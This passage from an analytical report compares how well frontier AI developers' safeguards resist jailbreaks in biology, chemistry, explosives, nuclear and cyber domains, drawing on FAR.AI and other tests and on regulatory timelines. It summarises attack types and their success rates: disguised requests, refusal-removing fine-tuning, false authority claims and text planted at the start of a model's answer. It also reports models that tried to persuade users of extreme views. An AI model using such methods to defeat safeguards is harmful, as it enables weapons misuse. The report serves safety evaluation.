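But FAR.AI used the same disguises in every domain, and they didn't produce a universal jailbreak in biology. If Google's safeguards can detect a disguised request about a pathogen, similar safeguards trained on explosives should be able to detect one about a bomb.

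In SecureBio's retests, Gemini was much stricter about hazardous biology than before, with no noticeable loss on harmless questions. In Google's case, this is evidence against the objection that biology filters work only by blocking almost everything biological. The same approach in chemistry would block a great many students.

Gleave suggested another technical reason, which is that developers find it hard to produce realistic long conversations for training, so a model may not learn to notice a harmful purpose that emerges gradually. This may well be a problem for long projects, but it can't explain FAR.AI's results. The testers put each request in a single message, sometimes with a few fixed follow-ups, and that purpose was present from the start.

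### What Claude's and GPT's results add

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks in all five domains, so at least two developers know how to protect chemistry, explosives and cyber against common fixed attacks. Technical difficulty could still explain uneven protection at other companies if these subjects take longer to protect and these two developers had been working on them for longer.

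The two companies also seem to have used different methods. Anthropic's system blocked every plain request before Claude began to answer. OpenAI's system let through nearly all the plain chemical requests, but GPT refused them and withstood the attacks. This suggests that a developer can protect chemistry without shutting off much of the subject.

OpenAI and Google each blocked about 3% of plain technical chemistry requests in advance and none of the plain, openly harmful ones. But an attacker could expect to spend about $307 to find a universal chemical jailbreak for Gemini, while FAR.AI found none for GPT. The difference must therefore come mostly from the models' own training, from checks on their reasoning and answers, or from input filters that react to signs of a jailbreak. OpenAI has published papers on several of these methods.

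FAR.AI didn't measure how many harmless chemistry questions each model refused, so Claude and GPT may have gained their protection by refusing too many of them. The test also left out adaptive attacks, in which an attacker could keep adjusting a request until it looked innocent. Such attacks might work better in subjects where harmful and harmless questions are hard to tell apart.

### Open-weight models

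Technical difficulty explains much more about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's outer safeguards and fine-tune it (train it further) to remove its refusals.

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on harmful examples. They used a version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 and three hosted models that customers could fine-tune through an online service (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a measure of how harmful their answers were. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

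Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on answers would have protected the three hosted models against this attack, and that "developers barely seem to be even trying". The weakness was therefore largely a matter of choice for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The filter would not have protected R1, because anyone running their own copy could leave it out, and DeepSeek had no comparable fix for copies that people had already downloaded. Neither hosted nor downloadable models had a reliable defence against more sophisticated fine-tuning attacks.

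FAR.AI tested a newer DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026. According to *Security Stress Test*, it refused every direct harmful request, but three simple attacks defeated it almost completely:

| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for the previous model | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
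| Text planted at the start of the model's answer | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks didn't make its answers much less useful.

This test is weaker evidence of technical difficulty than it first appears, because FAR.AI ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have screened requests and answers as other companies do. It could also have trained the new model to resist a jailbreak that was already circulating on social media. Gleave thinks open-weight developers could easily adopt more of the refusal training that other companies use, which would at least make simple jailbreak prompts less effective. DeepSeek can still fix its own service, though not the copies people have already downloaded.

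Attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain, and the model was no stronger in biology than elsewhere. If biology were naturally much easier to protect, even a model with few defences might have shown some advantage there. The lack of one suggests that Gemini and Grok resisted biology attacks because their developers had added safeguards for that subject. This evidence is limited, because differences between domains are hard to detect when nearly every attack succeeds.

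Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising defence for open-weight models, because the protection stays with the model when someone downloads it. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model never learned. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists filtering among five safeguard practices in current use. Gleave said that several studies had found the method effective, and that few users would miss the papers on anthrax.

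An attacker can put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the model on the missing material. Gleave expects this to take at least millions of tokens, and probably far more, which makes it much more expensive than removing refusals. A user could also give the model a dangerous document and ask for help understanding it.

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge is narrow and easy to separate, so like classifiers, it works less well for dual-use knowledge. Removing papers on a few pathogens leaves most of biology intact, but a model that learns to program well also learns much of what it needs for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of a set of hacking tasks after Moonshot removed the hacking material from its training data.

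Researchers are also trying to develop safeguards that are harder to tamper with. Gradient routing trains a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of it. The developer can then release the model without that part and share the full version only with trusted users. Another method embeds refusals so deeply that removing them damages the model's other abilities. Neither method would stop someone who could afford to train a model from scratch, which Gleave thinks would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

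### A test that would separate the two explanations

For hosted models, the missing evidence is how much over-refusal each company would have to accept in each domain. A tester could run the same attacks in every domain, and also ask harmless questions that are as close as possible to the dangerous ones. The two results would give an estimate of how well a company's safeguards separate harmful from harmless requests:

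d = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful requests stopped) + Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests answered)

Φ⁻¹ reverses the earlier calculation by turning a share back into a distance on the danger scale. Safeguards that stop 95% of harmful requests and answer 99% of harmless ones have a d of about 4. If they stop the same 95% but answer only 64% of harmless requests, d is about 2. A company can't raise d just by refusing more requests, because it then answers fewer harmless ones.

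If chemistry and cyber are inherently harder to protect than biology, d should be lower in those domains at every company, including Anthropic and OpenAI. If Google and SpaceXAI instead neglected those domains, d should be fairly even across domains for Claude and GPT and fall sharply outside biology only for Gemini and Grok. A small drop for Claude and GPT and a large one for Gemini and Grok would suggest that difficulty explains only the part of the drop that all four share.

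Much of the necessary material exists. FAR.AI has the attacks, SecureBio has matched sets of hazardous and harmless biology questions, and Artificial Analysis already scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones. The main thing missing is a set of harmless questions for the other domains, as carefully graded as SecureBio's.

In Gray Swan's results from late 2026, a single jailbreak attempt was less likely to succeed for chemical weapons than for biological ones against GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. This is some evidence that chemistry isn't much harder to protect. But the two sets of requests may not be equally difficult, and the rates don't show how many harmless chemistry questions the models refused.

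## What came first, and whether weaker developers improve under pressure

If outside pressure produced the strong safeguards, it should have come before them, and developers with weak safeguards should improve once they face similar pressure. Dates can test the first prediction fairly well but are less helpful for the second, because Google and SpaceXAI released new models, changed their filters and faced several kinds of pressure within the same few months.

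### Anthropic and OpenAI acted before the laws applied

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promise the White House that they will test models for risks such as biological and cyber misuse | Promise |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety policy | Promise |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including all four in FAR.AI's test, agree at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies | Promise |
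| January 2025 | Anthropic describes its classifiers | Safeguard |
| May 2025 | Anthropic deploys classifiers with Claude Opus 4 | Safeguard |
| July 2025 | OpenAI deploys layered defences with ChatGPT Agent | Safeguard |
| August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | Law |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Law |
| August 2026 | The EU gains the power to fine developers of these models | Law |

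Timm and colleagues trace the strongest safeguards in their test to deployments by Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Anthropic's came about three months before the EU's first binding duties took effect and 15 months before the EU could impose a fine. OpenAI's came a few weeks before the duties took effect and 13 months before fines were possible.

Both companies were following their own policies. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN threshold at which its policy required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, forbids releasing a model with "High" capabilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI had some warning, because it had already described an earlier system, deep research, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

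Anthropic and OpenAI may have acted first only because their models became dangerous first, but a difference of a few months can't explain why Gemini and Grok stayed weak. By late August 2025 all four companies had said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and almost a year later Gemini and Grok were still weak in four domains.

The laws also drew on what companies were already doing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for risk tiers based on what a model can do. Anthropic's 2023 policy already used capability levels of this kind.

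### Promises and laws that companies expected

The dates don't rule out a role for governments. If safeguards take about a year to mature, as Gleave estimates, Anthropic had to start work by about May 2024 and OpenAI by about July. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, and the Seoul summit took place in May. Both companies were probably building their defences just after making a public promise and while expecting legal duties.

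Google and xAI had the same reasons to act, though, since they also signed the Seoul commitments and offered their models in Europe. xAI, which had only just launched, was the only one of the four developers that didn't take part in the 2023 White House promise. Google did take part, so the promise can't explain why Gemini was so much weaker against jailbreaks than Claude and GPT.

Promises better explain which subjects the weaker companies protected. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the early voluntary commitments focused on biology. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* described safeguards against biological misuse and stated that frontier developers had committed to researching, implementing, validating and sharing them. A year later, biology was the only domain in which both Gemini and Grok withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

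xAI wasn't a member of the forum, yet Grok had the same pattern of strengths as Gemini. Either the expectation spread beyond the companies that had made the commitment, or both developers independently decided that biological weapons were the worst threat.

### Google: from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

Google first published its safety commitments in May 2024, in a framework it revised in February and September 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Twenty-five months after the first version, FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that Google's outer filters stopped nearly all plain biology requests but almost nothing in the other domains. Anthropic took 20 months to go from its first policy to classifiers in a released model.

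Even the biology filter may have been recent. When SecureBio first ran its hazardous biology prompts, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model itself. Blocks from outside the model appeared only in a later run.

*BioTIER* (2026), the paper on this benchmark, describes tests run between April and July 2026. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June, possibly only weeks after the change. If it had tested in April, it might have found Gemini weak in biology too.

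FAR.AI's public ranking came out on 29 July, a month after the tests on Gemini, so it can't have caused this improvement. The dates are consistent with Google preparing for the EU's power to impose fines from August, for Gemini 4, or for the kind of government action that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June.

Gemini 4 seems to have gone further. Future AGI (2026), which sells tools for protecting AI applications, reports that Gemini 4 Argon screens conversations in real time for cyber and biological misuse. This fills one of the gaps FAR.AI identified, since it had found no sign of a cyber filter when it sent plain requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's safety report on Argon has separate sections on resistance to jailbreaks in cyber and in chemistry and biology, but none on radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, where FAR.AI had also jailbroken Gemini.

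Later test results suggest that Google's defenses against chemical weapons requests have caught up with its defenses against biological ones. In Gray Swan's tests, attempts on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded about equally often for both kinds of weapon. But these tests don't count universal jailbreaks, and Neon may be better at refusing for reasons unrelated to its filters. Measuring Google's progress would require a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same test.

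FAR.AI's ranking may have influenced these changes, but it probably didn't start them. Argon became generally available to developers on 13 October, only 76 days after the ranking appeared and far short of the year Gleave thinks new safeguards need. Google could have moved faster by extending its biology system. A company with an established system can fix a narrow fault quickly, as OpenAI did when it corrected GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals within a week of SecureBio's report.

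Publishing a weakness doesn't always lead to an improvement. In August 2025 FAR.AI reported on how readily leading models would try to persuade users of extreme views. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. FAR.AI had made similar criticisms of GPT, Claude and Gemini, but *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, its follow-up on newer models, reports that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had got worse. These tests didn't involve jailbreaks.

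### xAI's responses to criticism

xAI has reacted quickly to public criticism several times, usually with narrow measures or new documents. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. A user of the forum LessWrong tested the model over the next two days and published the results as *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). By 15 July xAI had added simple keyword filters for topics such as chemical and biological weapons, but they stopped none of the methods in the post. The user spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff and saw no further changes by the next day.

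Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, which a researcher at a rival company called "reckless". On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Risk Management Framework* (2025). The criticism may have hastened them, but xAI also had another reason to write a safety policy, because it had promised in Seoul to publish one.

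xAI's next framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, and its new title echoes the law's own term. This is the clearest case in the four timelines of a legal deadline producing a result, but the result was a document, and the opening of its section on malicious use repeats the August text almost word for word.

In January 2026 xAI came under much heavier pressure because users of the social network X had been getting Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations. By mid-January, X had limited image generation to paying users and then announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs to show real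 people in revealing clothes.

So regulators can get this company to act within weeks. But it could respond to the scandal by restricting one feature, which is much easier than building a classifier that withstands disguised requests about explosives. Officials were also asking about images, not weapons. Six months later, FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5's safeguards in four domains.

xAI's own tests may have given it little reason to worry about jailbreaks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, reports that jailbreaks by users produced a violation in only 1–2% of cases. For an earlier model, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the jailbreak test as an internal set of one-message templates. If xAI still used a set like that, it could have trained Grok to resist familiar attacks without making it resistant to new combinations. FAR.AI's attacks on Grok 4.3 about three months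 later were combinations of that kind.

The Grok 4.20 card also shows that the model failed 30% of the time on a test of openly malicious agent tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, and that attackers succeeded in 33% of prompt-injection tests. The company was willing to publish these bad results, which suggests that its jailbreak test missed the problem.

### Grok 4.3 against Grok 4.5

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 two weeks apart. In biology, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5's defenses were as weak as Grok 4.3's or weaker.

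The drop from ten to zero is unlikely to be pure chance. If both models were equally robust, an attack that worked on only one of them would be equally likely to work on either. If the ten attacks were also independent, the probability that all of them would work only on Grok 4.3 would be (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000. But FAR.AI's attacks share techniques, and if the ten were variants of three tricks, the probability would be (1/2)^3, or one in eight.

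A small improvement could also have caused the whole drop, because the scorer missed about a third of real successes in biology and an attack needed 54 recorded successes to count. Suppose these misses were independent of one another:

| True success rate of an attack | Expected recorded successes, out of 72 | Chance of reaching 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48 | about 8% |
| 90% | 43 | about 0.6% |

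On these assumptions, lowering the attacks' true success rate from 100% to 90% would cut ten recorded jailbreaks to about one. Grok 4.5 probably got better at resisting biology attacks, but the counts don't show by how much.

FAR.AI also limited Grok 4.3's answers to 8,192 tokens but allowed Grok 4.5 up to 30,000. Longer answers have more room for dangerous details, which could make Grok 4.5 look weaker in the other domains. Timm and colleagues found that the lower limit might have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers, so the different limits probably had little effect.

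The biology improvement came before the ranking was public, so the ranking can't explain it. Private reports don't explain it well either. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025 concerned chemical weapons, but chemistry didn't improve. SpaceX had also taken over xAI in February 2026, which may have changed the company's staff, budgets and plans. The simplest explanation is that xAI was already working on biology and hadn't started on the other subjects, but no published record confirms this.

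### Newer versions of Grok

Newer versions of Grok have mostly done better, although on easier tests than FAR.AI's. Only F5 Labs measured jailbreak resistance both before and after. Grok's score rose by 77 points from version 4.3 to 4.7. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose by about five points between the same two editions of the test, so changes in the test alone are unlikely to explain Grok's rise. F5 Labs lists the newer model as "Grok 4.7 High", which appears to refer to its reasoning setting. If F5 Labs ran Grok 4.3 at a lower setting, some of the gain came from longer reasoning.

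xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), which announced LatchBio's results for Grok 4.6 on 1 September, claims substantial gains in refusals and biosecurity over Grok 4.3 and 4.5. It appeared 34 days after FAR.AI's ranking. SpaceXAI could have adjusted its refusal training in that time, but LatchBio had already tested earlier versions of the model, so at least part of the work was probably under way.

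The announcement also helps explain why SpaceXAI later loosened Grok 4.7's biology filters. It describes the risk of refusing useful biological work as "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". A company that holds this view will relax a filter when researchers complain, even if outsiders have just criticised its safeguards. SecureBio had already seen a similar fall in refusals with Grok 4.20.

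SpaceXAI says its filters reject harmful requests before they reach Grok, whereas LatchBio found that the model itself made nearly all the refusals. Both can be right, because the tests differed. SecureBio asked about hazardous biology directly, and outer filters blocked many of its prompts. LatchBio hid the hazard in data files or mislabelled material, which a filter for dangerous topics could easily miss. Grok itself seems to have become better at judging requests, while its outer filters have become more permissive for at least some of them.

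### What it would take to show cause

Showing that a rule improved safeguards would take a rule that applies in some cases and not in others, with the same test before and after it takes effect. Economists call the calculation a difference-in-differences:

effect = (C₁ − C₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

C is the attack success rate where the rule applies, U is the rate where it doesn't, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Subtracting the change in U removes improvements that would have happened anyway, for example because a new model is better at refusing.

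The state laws make such a comparison possible within a single company. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers radiological and nuclear weapons but doesn't list conventional explosives. In a hypothetical example, the success rate of attacks on a model's nuclear safeguards falls from 60% before the law to 30% afterwards, while the rate for explosives falls from 60% to 50%. The law's estimated effect is the 30-point drop for nuclear weapons minus the 10-point drop for explosives, or a reduction of 20 percentage points. This might understate the effect, because a filter built for nuclear weapons could also block some requests about conventional explosives.

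Nobody ran FAR.AI's attacks before SB 53 took effect, so there are no earlier results for comparison. Six months after it took effect, FAR.AI found Grok slightly cheaper to break on radiological and nuclear requests than on explosives, and Gemini slightly more expensive. This is no evidence that the law had an effect, but the missing earlier measurement matters because requests about explosives may be naturally harder or easier to guard against.

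FAR.AI's cyber tests can't show whether Claude improved more than GPT after the export controls of June 2026, which applied only to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had already withstood every attack, as did the models that followed them, so neither company's score could improve. Measuring a difference would take harder attacks, including ones that adapt to each model's responses.

Any such comparison also needs the dates of the tests, because a model's refusals can change within months. Developers with access to a benchmark can train on it, so SecureBio withholds some questions to detect this. A developer under pressure to improve its ranking has a particular reason to train for the test. Testing its models with attacks they haven't seen would show whether its safeguards had improved beyond the benchmark.

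Company records could show when and why a developer decided to add safeguards, which test scores can't. If Google approved its chemistry and cyber filters in early 2026, FAR.AI's ranking didn't prompt them, but if it approved them in August, the ranking may well have. Minutes and budget requests would also show whether managers were thinking about fines, customers, a competitor's shutdown or the danger itself. The Illinois audits could reveal some of this from 2028, because auditors will see unredacted documents, but the law doesn't require them to report why a company acted.
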